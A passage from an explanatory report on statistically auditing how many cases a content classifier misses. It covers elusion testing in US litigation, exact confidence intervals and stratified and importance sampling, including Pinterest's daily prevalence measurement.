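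Reading everything also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. In the million-item collection, reviewers would read 993 harmless items for every missed case they found. On a seized phone, these could include messages from the owner's children, doctor or lawyer. The senders may never learn that a stranger has read them. Software also intrudes when it scans these messages, but no person learns what an unflagged message says. Lowering the threshold exposes more harmless items to human readers. In the table above, the number rises from 2,000 at the original setting to about 195,000 at 98% recall.

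Reviewers may also have to look at violence, abuse or hatred. Most of this material is in the flagged items, where a reviewer would see 40 real cases an hour. Reading the unflagged items would add only 1,000 cases over thousands of hours, but they would come without warning. Having three people review each item also triples how often someone has to see it. In the Twitter study, each of the 36 labellers had 45,000 tweets to read. Tonneau and colleagues screened the labellers beforehand, warned them about the content and let them withdraw at any time.

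## Testing a random sample of unflagged items

An auditor can estimate how many cases a classifier missed by reading a random sample of the items it did not flag. In the million-item collection, one person could read 3,000 unflagged items in 50 hours, compared with about 16,600 hours for all 994,000. On average, the sample would contain about three of the 1,000 missed cases. A sample of this size is enough to reveal a very poor classifier, but it leaves a wide range of possible values for recall.

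### Drawing and labelling the sample

The auditor starts by defining the population, the exact list of items the estimate will describe. It should include everything that never reached a reviewer, such as messages a keyword search discarded and files the software could not open. It should exclude items that cannot be cases. If half the unflagged messages in a gang investigation date from before the gang existed, including them halves the elusion rate without changing the number of misses, and reading them takes up half the auditor's reading time. The items must also still exist, so this test cannot be used for British live face recognition, where police delete unmatched faces.

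A computer then picks items from the list so that each has the same chance of selection. The first 3,000 messages on the list would be a poor sample, because the misses may be concentrated elsewhere. Taking 3,000 messages from 60 whole conversations would also be a poor choice, because neighbouring messages resemble each other and so carry less information than 3,000 separate picks. Reviewers can still read the surrounding conversation for context, as long as they label only the selected message.

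As with flagged items, reviewers should record their own label before they see the classifier's decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends a second pass in which reviewers see the decision, reconsider any disagreement and log every label they change. But if the sample contains only unflagged items, reviewers can guess the classifier's decision for all of them. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) warns that people may also judge borderline items differently when nearly everything they read is irrelevant. Mixing in a few hundred flagged items helps with both problems, and the auditor can use the same labels to estimate precision. Reviewers need to label carefully because overlooking one of three real cases in the unflagged sample lowers the estimate of missed cases by a third.

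### From three misses to a range for recall

Suppose the reviewers find three real cases among the 3,000 sampled items. The estimated elusion rate is 0.1%, which implies 994 missed cases among the 994,000 unflagged items and a recall of 80%. The collection actually contains 1,000 missed cases, so the estimate is almost exactly right, but the auditor cannot know this. About 5% of samples this size would contain no missed cases, and about 19% would contain five or more.

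The margin-of-error formula that worked for precision fails with so few misses. It gives a range of −0.01% to 0.21%, and an elusion rate cannot be negative. Auditors can use an exact interval instead, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. It starts from the chance of finding exactly k misses in a sample of n items when the true elusion rate is p:

chance of k misses = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

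Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The upper limit of the interval is the elusion rate at which a sample of 3,000 would have a 2.5% chance of containing three misses or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing three or more. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 2998) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 2997) gives the upper.

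| | Elusion rate | Missed cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on misses | 0.021% | about 200 | 95% |
| Estimate | 0.10% | 994 | 80% |
| Upper limit on misses | 0.29% | about 2,900 | 58% |

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that recall is between about 58% and 95%. This range assumes that reviewers have read all 6,000 flagged items and so know that 4,000 of them are real cases. If the 4,000 is also an estimate from a sample, the auditor has to account for both uncertainties when calculating the range. Wei and colleagues suggest doing this with a bootstrap, a simulation that repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled items and recalculates recall each time.

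### When the sample contains no misses

If the elusion rate is p, the chance that a randomly chosen unflagged item is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n such items are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the auditor finds the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A sample of 3,000 with no missed cases gives an upper limit of 0.1%, or about 990 missed cases among all unflagged items, so recall is at least about 80%.

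The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas the interval for three misses left 2.5% on each side. Allowing only a 2.5% risk would change the 3 to 3.7 and lower the guaranteed recall to 77%. An auditor should choose between 5% and 2.5% before seeing the result.

Finding no missed cases in a sample may not rule out low recall. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that 300 clean items are enough to show an elusion rate below about 1%. But in the million-item collection, an elusion rate of 1% would mean 9,940 missed cases and a recall of 29%.

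### How many labels a closer estimate needs

Wei and colleagues work out how many labels an auditor needs to estimate a rate p to within a given percentage of its own value. The standard error of the estimate, which measures how far it typically falls from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For 95% confidence, 1.96 standard errors must equal r × p, where r is the tolerance, such as 0.2 for 20%. Solving for n gives:

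n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (r² × p)

| Rate | Labels to get within 20% | Labels to get within 10% | Labels to get within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 6,127 | 24,508 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of misses in the sample. An estimate within 20% of the true rate takes about 96 misses, which means reading about 96,000 items if one in 1,000 is a miss. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of items to read. The last figure in the table exceeds the million items in the collection because the formula assumes an unlimited supply. With 994,000 unflagged items to draw from, the auditor would need to read about 600,000.

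For the million-item collection, 95,941 labels would narrow the range for recall to between 77% and 83%. At a minute each, they would take about 1,600 hours. Short, simple items go faster. The person who labelled Reddit comments for Wei and colleagues got through about 600 an hour, and at that speed the job would take 160 hours. An auditor who can accept a wider range needs fewer labels. If misses turned up at the expected rate, 10,000 labels would put recall between about 69% and 89%, and 30,000 between about 74% and 86%.

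Measuring a poor classifier's recall takes far fewer labels. The ten-word filter that Wei and colleagues tested on news comments had an elusion rate of 4.1%, so 2,247 random labels would be enough to place its recall between 29% and 38%. An operator needs the most labels to prove that a classifier misses few cases. Using classifier scores to decide where to sample can reduce that number.

### The elusion test in court

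American lawyers have used this method for years under the name "elusion test". In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents, and in a large case it finds them with keywords or a classifier. Lawyers call the documents that the search doesn't flag the "null set", and in an elusion test they review a random sample of them.

Lawyers have good reason not to rely on their own impressions of a search. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which experienced lawyers searched a collection they knew well. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%.

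In 2018, the City of Rockford, Illinois, was suing the drug company Mallinckrodt over the price of a medicine called Acthar. Both sides had agreed to search for documents by keyword, but the city also wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents that the keywords didn't match. Mallinckrodt proposed that the two sides talk if the city came to believe that documents were missing, but the city would have had to notice the absence of documents it had never seen.

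Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample. His *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) explains that lawyers must certify their disclosures after a reasonable inquiry, and that sampling the null set is a reasonable way to check those disclosures. Mallinckrodt had objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it, and the judge expected the cost to be small for a case of this size. The company had to hand over any relevant documents in the sample and then discuss with the city whether to search again.

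Some courts have since decided that sampling the null set is not enough. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in this field, describes two such rulings, one in a lawsuit over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and one in a lawsuit over the price of insulin. In both, the defendant wanted to sample only the null set, but the court also required samples of the documents that reviewers had already read. Those samples show how many real cases the reviewers wrongly dismissed. The article cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100% and a sample of the whole collection gave 64%. The elusion test measured only the software, while the wider sample also measured the reviewers. The article's author has advised the plaintiffs in both lawsuits, but the difference between the two tests does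 not depend on that.

### Why a low elusion rate can hide poor recall

The Rockford order set a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g) in a Keyword Search* (2018) puts the required sample at about 2,400 documents, however large the null set. This number comes from the standard margin-of-error formula, with the cautious assumption that half the documents are relevant. But 2 percentage points is a very wide margin when cases are rare. In the million-item collection, an elusion rate of 2% would mean nearly 20,000 missed cases and a recall of 17%.

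The sample can support a tighter conclusion than its 2-point margin suggests. If 2,400 items from the million-item collection contained no misses, the rule of three would put recall at 76% or more. The auditor has to calculate this from the result, because the margin doesn't measure recall.

Whether an elusion rate is low enough depends on how many cases the search found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* compares two collections of 150,000 documents. In each, the software set aside 100,000 documents as probably irrelevant, and reviewers found five relevant documents in a sample of 383 from that set. This implies between 400 and 3,000 missed documents in each collection. Recall is therefore between 91% and 99% in the collection where the search had found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% in the one where it had found 4,000.

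Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with even rarer cases. An initial sample suggests that about 10,000 documents in a collection of 500,000 are relevant. The software selects 8,500 documents, and reviewers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 from the rest. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but the estimated recall is 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the sampling error in the initial estimate of 10,000.

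Another standard number, 385, causes similar confusion. A sample of 385 gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less for any simple proportion. Recall is a proportion of the relevant documents, so estimating it that closely requires a sample with 385 relevant documents. Some lawyers believe that any 385 documents are enough. In the million-item collection, an auditor would have to read about 77,000 items to find 385 relevant ones. Dimm cites simulations by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack of methods that combined two samples of 385 documents each. When 1% of documents were relevant, the recall estimates were off by 25 percentage points or more, instead of the 5 that users expected.

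The ACEDS article on sample sizes suggests working backwards from the recall an operator needs. Suppose the search has found 4,000 relevant documents. For recall to be at least 75%, the collection can contain at most 4,000 ÷ 0.75, or 5,333, relevant documents, so the search can have missed at most 1,333. Among 100,000 unread documents, that is an elusion rate of 1.33%. Finding no more than seven relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 unread ones would show that the true rate is below 1.33%.

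In the million-item collection, the same 1,333 misses would be spread over 994,000 items, so the highest acceptable elusion rate is 0.13%. By the rule of three, a sample of about 2,240 items could confirm that the rate is within this limit only if it contained no misses. The classifier in the example has 80% recall, which meets the 75% target, but a sample of that size would still contain at least one miss about nine times in ten.

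### Accepting or rejecting a classifier

An accept-on-zero test passes a classifier only if the sample contains no missed cases. It protects well against accepting a bad classifier, but it rejects many good ones. In the version Dimm examines, a classifier with a recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, but a classifier needs a recall of about 94% before it is more likely to pass than fail. A single doubtful label can also decide the result, which gives anyone hoping for a pass a reason to call a borderline item harmless.

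A larger sample that allows a few misses is less likely to fail a good classifier, but reviewers have to read more. Dimm proposes a test with up to five stages that stops as soon as the result is clear. The auditor draws items at random from the whole collection, flagged and unflagged, until reviewers have found 25 real cases, then counts how many of those the classifier had flagged. The classifier passes if the count is very high and fails if it is very low. Otherwise, reviewers continue until they have found 50 real cases, and the auditor counts again, repeating the process in later stages if needed. The table gives the pass and fail limits for a target recall of 75%.

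| Real cases found so far | Fail if the classifier flagged | Pass if the classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

Dimm chose the limits so that, over all five stages, a classifier with a recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing and one with a recall above 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. A classifier with a recall of exactly 75% has about an even chance of passing, so an operator who considers 75% good enough should set a lower target, such as 70%.

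The saving depends on how far the true recall is from the target. In the million-item collection, where one item in 200 is a real case, finding 400 cases means reading about 80,000 items. For a classifier with 80% recall, the staged test would need about 183 real cases on average, or about 36,500 items. At 90% recall, the average drops to 50 cases, or about 10,000 items. This gives operators a reason to aim well above the minimum, since the shorter test partly offsets the extra effort of finding more cases.

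The staged test gives only a pass or a fail. Dimm warns against calculating recall from the same sample, because a lucky run of flagged cases can end the test early. The estimate would tend to be too high for a classifier that passed and too low for one that failed. An operator who has to publish a recall figure needs a sample of fixed size.

### Measuring misses is not the same as finding them

A random sample finds missed cases only in proportion to its size. The sample of 3,000 covers 0.3% of the unflagged items in the million-item collection, so it would find only about 3 of the 1,000 missed cases. A sample of 10%, or 99,400 items, would take more than 1,600 hours to read. It would measure the elusion rate to within about 20% and find about 100 missed cases, raising recall from 80% to 82%.

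Laboratories that look for early signs of cervical cancer have worked with this limitation for decades. US federal rules require them to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that their screeners judged negative. They must choose some of these at random, and the screeners should not know which slides a colleague will check. The laboratory must finish the re-examination before it reports the results, so any woman whose abnormality it catches gets a correct result. But if 20 of 10,000 smears judged negative were actually abnormal, a random 10% would contain about two of them, and the other 18 women would receive a false all-clear.

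The rules improve these odds by requiring laboratories to include patients at higher risk. CAP Today reports that an accreditation checklist now extends this requirement to smears that a laboratory examined because the patient had tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Including these patients finds more missed abnormalities for the same work. It also makes the error rate higher among the re-examined slides than among all negative slides, so a laboratory must weight the results to estimate its overall miss rate.

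A targeted search can be much better than a random sample at recovering missed items, as a patent dispute over portable fans shows. Deal Genius had searched its employees' emails for documents that its opponent, O2COOL, had asked for. It then read a random sample of 2,397 emails from the null set, the roughly 590,000 emails that its search had not returned, and found two relevant ones. O2COOL proposed a search that combined words for neck fans with the names of two people. That search returned 28 emails, all of them relevant.

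None of the 28 had been in the random sample, which covered only 0.4% of the null set. Even a perfectly run test had about an 89% chance of including none of them. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) nevertheless treats their absence as a reason to doubt the elusion test. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle the dispute, noted that Deal Genius had collected entire mailboxes, including many emails from outside the relevant period, which made relevant ones harder to find by chance. That is a fair criticism of how the company defined the population it sampled from.

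The sample had pointed to many more misses than the search recovered. Two in 2,397 is a rate of 0.08%, which Favro converted to about 530 relevant emails in a null set that had by then grown to 662,502. The exact confidence interval runs from about 70 to 2,000. Favro accepted that reading the whole null set would be disproportionate. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search, which had returned 18 new emails, or 50 with their attachments and related messages.

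### What to do when misses appear

The operator should first ask why the classifier missed each case. Suppose the three misses in the sample of 3,000 are the message about the blue bag, a photograph of a handwritten note and a message that misspells the name of a drug. The classifier may have missed the photograph because it reads only typed text. If so, every other photograph in the collection has the same problem. The misspelling suggests a gap in the classifier's vocabulary, and the blue bag message is suspicious only in context.

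Each cause suggests a different search for similar items. Investigators can run text recognition on all the photographs, search for other spellings of the drug's name and read what the two gang members wrote to each other around that Tuesday. If the cause is a technical fault, finding one missed item can lead investigators to many others. At the Serious Fraud Office, a single missed document could have revealed the fault that affected years of searches.

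Three misses are too few to show which cause is most common. Even if two had the same cause, that cause could account for between 9% and 99% of all the misses in the collection. The seriousness of a miss may matter more than its frequency. e-Discovery Team recommends resuming the search if the sample contains even one highly important document, but near-copies of documents already found are usually of little value. A police force could likewise tolerate missing the tenth message about a known theft but reopen its search after missing the first message about a planned shooting.

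The operator can then change the classifier, for example by training it on the new cases or lowering its threshold, and run it on the whole collection again. To test the new version, the operator needs a fresh random sample of the items it leaves unflagged. The old sample is no longer a fair test because the operator used its misses to make the changes. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise advise against testing a model on any items used to train or adjust it.

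A small new sample may not show whether the changes worked. Suppose they recover 200 missed cases, raising recall from 80% to 84%, and a new sample of 3,000 contains two misses. The exact interval for recall is then about 64% to 98%, which mostly overlaps the earlier 58% to 95%. The operator knows the 200 recovered cases are real, but would need a much larger sample to show that recall had improved.

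Repeating the test until the classifier passes is also misleading. If an inadequate classifier has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Operators should decide beforehand how many rounds to allow, and report the failures along with the pass.

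## Using classifier scores to choose the sample

A random sample of 3,000 unflagged items finds only about three misses because reviewers spend most of their time on items that look nothing like a case. The classifier has already scored every unflagged item, and an item that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero. An auditor can sample the likelier items more heavily and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the million-item collection, this can reduce the uncertainty by more than a third with no extra reading.

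### Why uneven sampling can be unbiased

Suppose reviewers read one in 40 of the items just below the threshold and one in 600 of the lowest-scoring items. A miss they find in the first group stands for 40 misses, and a miss they find in the second stands for 600. In general:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ πᵢ) over all misses in the sample

Here πᵢ is the chance that item i is sampled. Statisticians call this the inverse-probability or Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. If the audit were repeated many times, a miss with a one-in-600 chance of being sampled would turn up in about one audit in 600 and count as 600 there, so on average it would count as one. The same is true of every other miss, so the average estimate equals the true number of misses. This makes the estimator unbiased, although any single estimate may be far off.

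The auditor has to know each item's chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero, because no weight can make up for an item that could never enter the sample. The records of an ordinary review queue are therefore unsuitable. Leipus (2026) explains in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* that platforms often send only their highest-scoring items to reviewers, which leaves no way to count the misses among lower-scoring items.

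The scores don't have to be accurate. They affect which items people read, but people still decide which of those items are real cases. Wei and colleagues point out that poor scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. Wrong labels can bias it, because reweighting corrects only for how the items were chosen. In simulations with imperfect classifiers and imperfect moderators, Leipus found that targeted sampling could greatly reduce the variance of an estimate and still add a noticeable bias.

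### Dividing the unflagged items into groups

The simplest way to use the scores is stratified sampling. The auditor divides the unflagged items into groups by score, draws a random sample from each group and scales up the results:

estimated misses = N₁ × k₁ ÷ n₁ + N₂ × k₂ ÷ n₂ + …

Suppose the 994,000 unflagged items in the million-item collection fall into three groups. For each group, N is the number of items, n is the number that reviewers read, and k is the number of misses they find. The auditor doesn't know the numbers of misses in the table.

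| Group | Items | Misses | Labels | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 600 | 520 | 38 |
| Middle scores | 174,000 | 300 | 1,110 | 157 |
| Lowest scores | 800,000 | 100 | 1,370 | 584 |

If reviewers find 16 misses in the top group, two in the middle and none at the bottom, the estimate is 615 + 314 + 0 = 929 misses, for a recall of 81%. An auditor who forgot the weights would extrapolate from 18 misses in 3,000 items to nearly 6,000 missed cases and report a recall of 40%.

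The numbers of labels in the table come from a rule that makes the standard error as small as possible for a given total n:

labels for group h = n × Nₕsₕ ÷ (N₁s₁ + N₂s₂ + …), where sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

Here pₕ is the share of items in group h that are misses. A group gets more labels if it is large or if its items are hard to predict. When misses are rare, sₕ is close to the square root of pₕ, so the sampling rate should be roughly proportional to the square root of the miss rate. Misses are 240 times as common in the top group as in the bottom one, so reviewers should read about 15 times as large a share of the top group.

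The standard error of the estimated number of misses is:

standard error = √(N₁²s₁² ÷ n₁ + N₂²s₂² ÷ n₂ + …)

For a purely random sample of 3,000, it is about 575 misses. The next table shows the results when the auditor divides the same 3,000 labels among the groups in different ways.

| Division of labels | Top, middle, bottom | Misses found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 60, 525, 2,415 | 3 | 570 |
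| Equal | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 32 | 379 |
| Optimal | 520, 1,110, 1,370 | 18 | 357 |
| Mostly the top group | 2,400, 300, 300 | 73 | 667 |

Sorting the items into groups hardly helps if the auditor samples every group at the same rate. Dividing the labels optimally among the groups gives the same precision as a random sample of about 7,800 items. Concentrating the labels on the top group finds the most misses but gives a worse estimate than random sampling, because it leaves too few labels for the other 974,000 items. An investigator who wants to recover missed evidence might still choose this approach.

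With the optimal division, two standard errors either side of the true figure would put recall between about 70% and 93%. That range is rough because it assumes that estimates vary smoothly around the truth, but each miss found in the bottom group adds 584 to the estimated total.

### Guessing the best division from a pilot

The optimal rule requires the miss rate in each group, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues therefore start with a pilot, in which people label a fixed number of items from every group. The auditor uses these labels to estimate the miss rates, works out the best division of the full budget, and adds labels to the groups that are still below their share. If a group's pilot already exceeds its share, it gets no further labels. The researchers also add one imaginary miss and one imaginary harmless item to each group, so that the estimated rate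 is not zero when a pilot finds no misses.

A small pilot can lead to a poor allocation of labels when misses are very rare. Suppose the auditor labels 50 items in each of the three groups and finds two misses in the top group and none elsewhere. With the imaginary items added, the estimated miss rate in the bottom group is 1 in 52, but the true rate is 1 in 8,000. The rule would then assign about 100, 520 and 2,380 labels to the three groups, giving a standard error of about 500. That is better than random sampling but much worse than dividing the labels equally.

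In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) go further and call the optimal division generally infeasible for monitoring, since learning how much each group varies would itself take many labels. But an operator who audits the same system every month can use the last few audits as the pilot. For a first audit, an equal division is reasonable if there are only a few groups.

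### How many labels grouping saves

Wei and colleagues tested grouping on the news comments that their ten-word filter had let through, for which random sampling needed 2,247 labels. They scored the comments with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on other comments from the same collection, and divided them by score into eight groups of equal size. With a pilot of 50 labels per group, they needed about 940 labels on average for the same precision. With a much simpler model based only on individual words, they needed about 1,240.

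With the best possible groups and division of labels, sampling with RoBERTa's scores would have taken only 353 labels, but an auditor would have to label every comment to find those groups. Adding more groups didn't always help, because each one needed its own pilot, and eventually the pilots used more labels than the finer groups saved.

The researchers also tried the method on six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks among comments that moderators had left up. They trained the scoring model on a different community, r/changemyview, where people debate their opinions. The table gives the number of labels needed to estimate the share of attacks to within 20%.

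| Community | Random sampling | Stratified sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/pcmasterrace | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% |
| r/AskReddit | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% |
| r/legaladvice | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% |
| r/sex | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% |
| r/politics | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% |
| r/wow | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% |

All six savings are smaller than the 58% for news comments, probably because the model learned to recognise attacks in one community and was then used in others. The researchers calculated them from a pilot of 400 labels in each community and did not run the full audits. Attacks were also fairly common, at between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments. In separate tests on the news comments, when cases were rarer, larger pilots were needed and extra groups no longer helped.

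### Giving each item its own chance

An auditor can also set each item's chance of selection directly from its score, without grouping items first. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each sampled item is still weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the estimate remains unbiased.

The underlying formulas date from the 1940s and 1950s, and platforms have used them for years. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube used variants of importance sampling to estimate the share of videos that broke its rules.

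*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) proposes sampling in batches to avoid the huge random samples that rare cases require. After each batch, the program uses the new labels to re-estimate which items are likely to be cases and adjusts each item's chance of being selected in the next batch. It records the chance each item had when it was selected so that it can weight the item correctly afterwards. The method was the best or close to it in six of seven tests against four other methods.

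In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) aimed for even smaller samples, of fewer than 300 labels. They tested image classifiers on categories that made up at most 0.1% of the pictures, and matched the precision of competing methods with up to ten times fewer labels. Part of this reduction came from sampling only from the highest-scoring items, starting with a pool a few times as large as the set the classifier flagged and widening it with each batch. The researchers acknowledge that this may undersample false negatives, but argue that the gain in precision far outweighs the slight bias.

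That trade-off may suit someone comparing image classifiers, but it is a bad one for an audit of misses. In the million-item collection, a program that sampled only from the 60,000 highest-scoring items, ten times the number flagged, could not draw any of the 100 misses in the lowest-scoring group. It would also leave out most of the middle group.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, two researchers at Amazon, divide items into groups and also give each item its own chance of being selected. They sample each group in proportion to its size, but within a group they favour items whose scores suggest an error. They tested this on six datasets that were already labelled, repeating each audit hundreds of times. The table shows how many times smaller the average squared error of their estimates was than with a random sample of the same size.

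| Dataset | Labels | Groups only | Individual chances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Private business data | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Smaller set of handwritten digits | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |

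A value of 9 means that about a ninth of the labels would give the same precision, and a value below 1 means that random sampling would have been better. The combination usually does best, and on the breast cancer data it beat random sampling even though the individual chances it used did worse than random sampling on their own. But it did clearly worse on the smaller set of digits, and on the private data its advantage disappeared at 2,500 labels. On MNIST, an adaptive method that updated its chances from early labels did better than the combination, with a value of 12.8 at 1,400 labels compared with 9.3.

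These results are encouraging for auditors, but most of the tests were easier than looking for misses at a rate of one in 1,000. The tests measured errors of every kind, and four of the six classifiers made errors on more than 2% of items. The table also shows selected settings from a larger set of trials, whereas an auditor has to decide how strongly to favour high scores before seeing any labels.

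### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, a site where people collect and share images, uses importance sampling every day to estimate the share of that day's views that went to content breaking a particular policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year. Because the estimate covers what people saw, it includes violations that Pinterest's enforcement had missed.

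Each item gets a weight based on its views that day and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models:

weight = views × (risk score + floor)

An item's chance of being picked on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. An image with 10,000 views and a risk score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 1,000 views and a score of 0.1. The floor is a small positive number that keeps an item eligible even if its risk score is almost zero. New content that has no score yet gets a substitute score, such as the day's median.

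The system has to choose from tens of millions of items without holding them all in memory. It gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) ÷ weight and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights usually have small results, but any item can get in by luck. After labelling, the system estimates prevalence with a formula that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943:

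prevalence = sum of (views ÷ p) over violating items in the sample ÷ sum of (views ÷ p) over all items in the sample

Here p is the item's chance of being picked on each draw. Views raise an item's importance and its chance of being picked by the same factor, so they cancel out, and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1 ÷ (risk score + floor). Pinterest also stores where each sampled item's views came from, so one sample can give separate figures for search results, individual countries, or older and newer content.

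Pinterest labels the sample with a language model that can read both images and text. The model uses a description of the policy that Pinterest's specialists have reviewed. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority view of three people, and afterwards people check a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling this way is about 15 times faster than with people alone and costs less than a tenth as much. The system uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for a typical policy. At a minute each, 10,000 labels would take one person about 167 hours.

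Those savings come from replacing human labels, so an auditor who uses human reviewers would not get them from better sampling. Pinterest's sampling makes the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as large as it would be if Pinterest chose items by views alone, but it probably reduces the number of labels needed by a smaller factor. In a simulation by the same researchers, using risk scores nearly quadrupled the share of violating items in the sample, from 0.5% to 1.9%, and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Without the scores, narrowing the interval that much would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

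Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise the estimates are. The researchers show in a separate analysis that the language model's own errors can also distort the estimates.

### Misses that score as harmless

The message about the blue bag looks harmless out of context, so a classifier could easily give it one of the lowest scores in the collection. A score-based sample seldom includes such a message, and when it does, the message carries a very large weight.

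Even with the optimal division of labels in the three-group example, 84% of audits would find no misses in the bottom group. Their estimates would average about 900 misses, slightly below the true 1,000. The other 16% would find at least one, and each miss found there would add 584 to the estimate. Over many audits the estimates average to the true total, but an operator usually runs only one audit.

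The problem gets worse if the classifier has an unsuspected blind spot. Suppose the bottom group contains 1,000 misses instead of 100, so recall is really 68%. With the optimal division from the earlier example, 18% of audits would find none of these misses and would typically estimate recall at about 82%. If the auditor concentrated on the top group and read only 300 items from the bottom, 69% of audits would find none. With a purely random sample of 3,000 items, only about 5% of audits would find none.

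Finding no misses in a sample of the lowest-scoring items is therefore weak evidence that few exist there. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,370 items still allows for up to about 1,750 misses among the 800,000. An auditor should report that limit along with the overall estimate.

A tiny floor does little to solve this. Dobi and colleagues set the floor at one millionth in their simulation, which makes an item with a score of zero about a million times less likely to be sampled than an item with a score of 1 and the same number of views. The floor meets the mathematical condition for an unbiased estimate, but a sample of 10,000 would almost never contain an item with a score of zero.

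Auditors can detect some of these problems with the effective sample size, a measure that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

effective sample size = (a₁ + a₂ + …)² ÷ (a₁² + a₂² + …)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights of the sampled items. If 3,000 items all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 3,000. If one item has half the total weight, the effective sample size is less than 4, however many other items there are.

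Some reduction in effective sample size is normal. In the three-group example, the optimal division has an effective sample size of about 2,000, although it gives a better estimate than 3,000 random labels. The measure accounts for uneven weights but not for the advantage of looking where misses are common. However, a very large drop is a warning, such as the drop to about 440 when the division concentrates on the top group.

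Dobi and colleagues used simulated samples of 10,000 labels to test how strongly an operator can favour high-scoring items by raising the risk score to higher powers.

| Power of the risk score | Effective sample size, as a share of labels | Width of confidence interval, relative to power 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | about 0.85 |
| 4 | about 1% | 2.9 |

With scores raised to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate, so the 10,000 labels had an effective sample size of about 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend the lowest power that finds enough violations, and Pinterest uses a power of 1.

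The effective sample size can also stay high while the estimate becomes less precise. When the researchers made the risk scores less accurate, the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the effective sample size rose slightly. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations found. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a blind spot, because items that never enter the sample can't affect the weights or the violation count.

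### Keeping part of the sample random

An auditor can guard against blind spots by drawing part of the sample at random from all unflagged items, regardless of score. This also limits the weights. If a third of the draws are random, no miss can have more than three times the weight it would have in a purely random sample of the same size.

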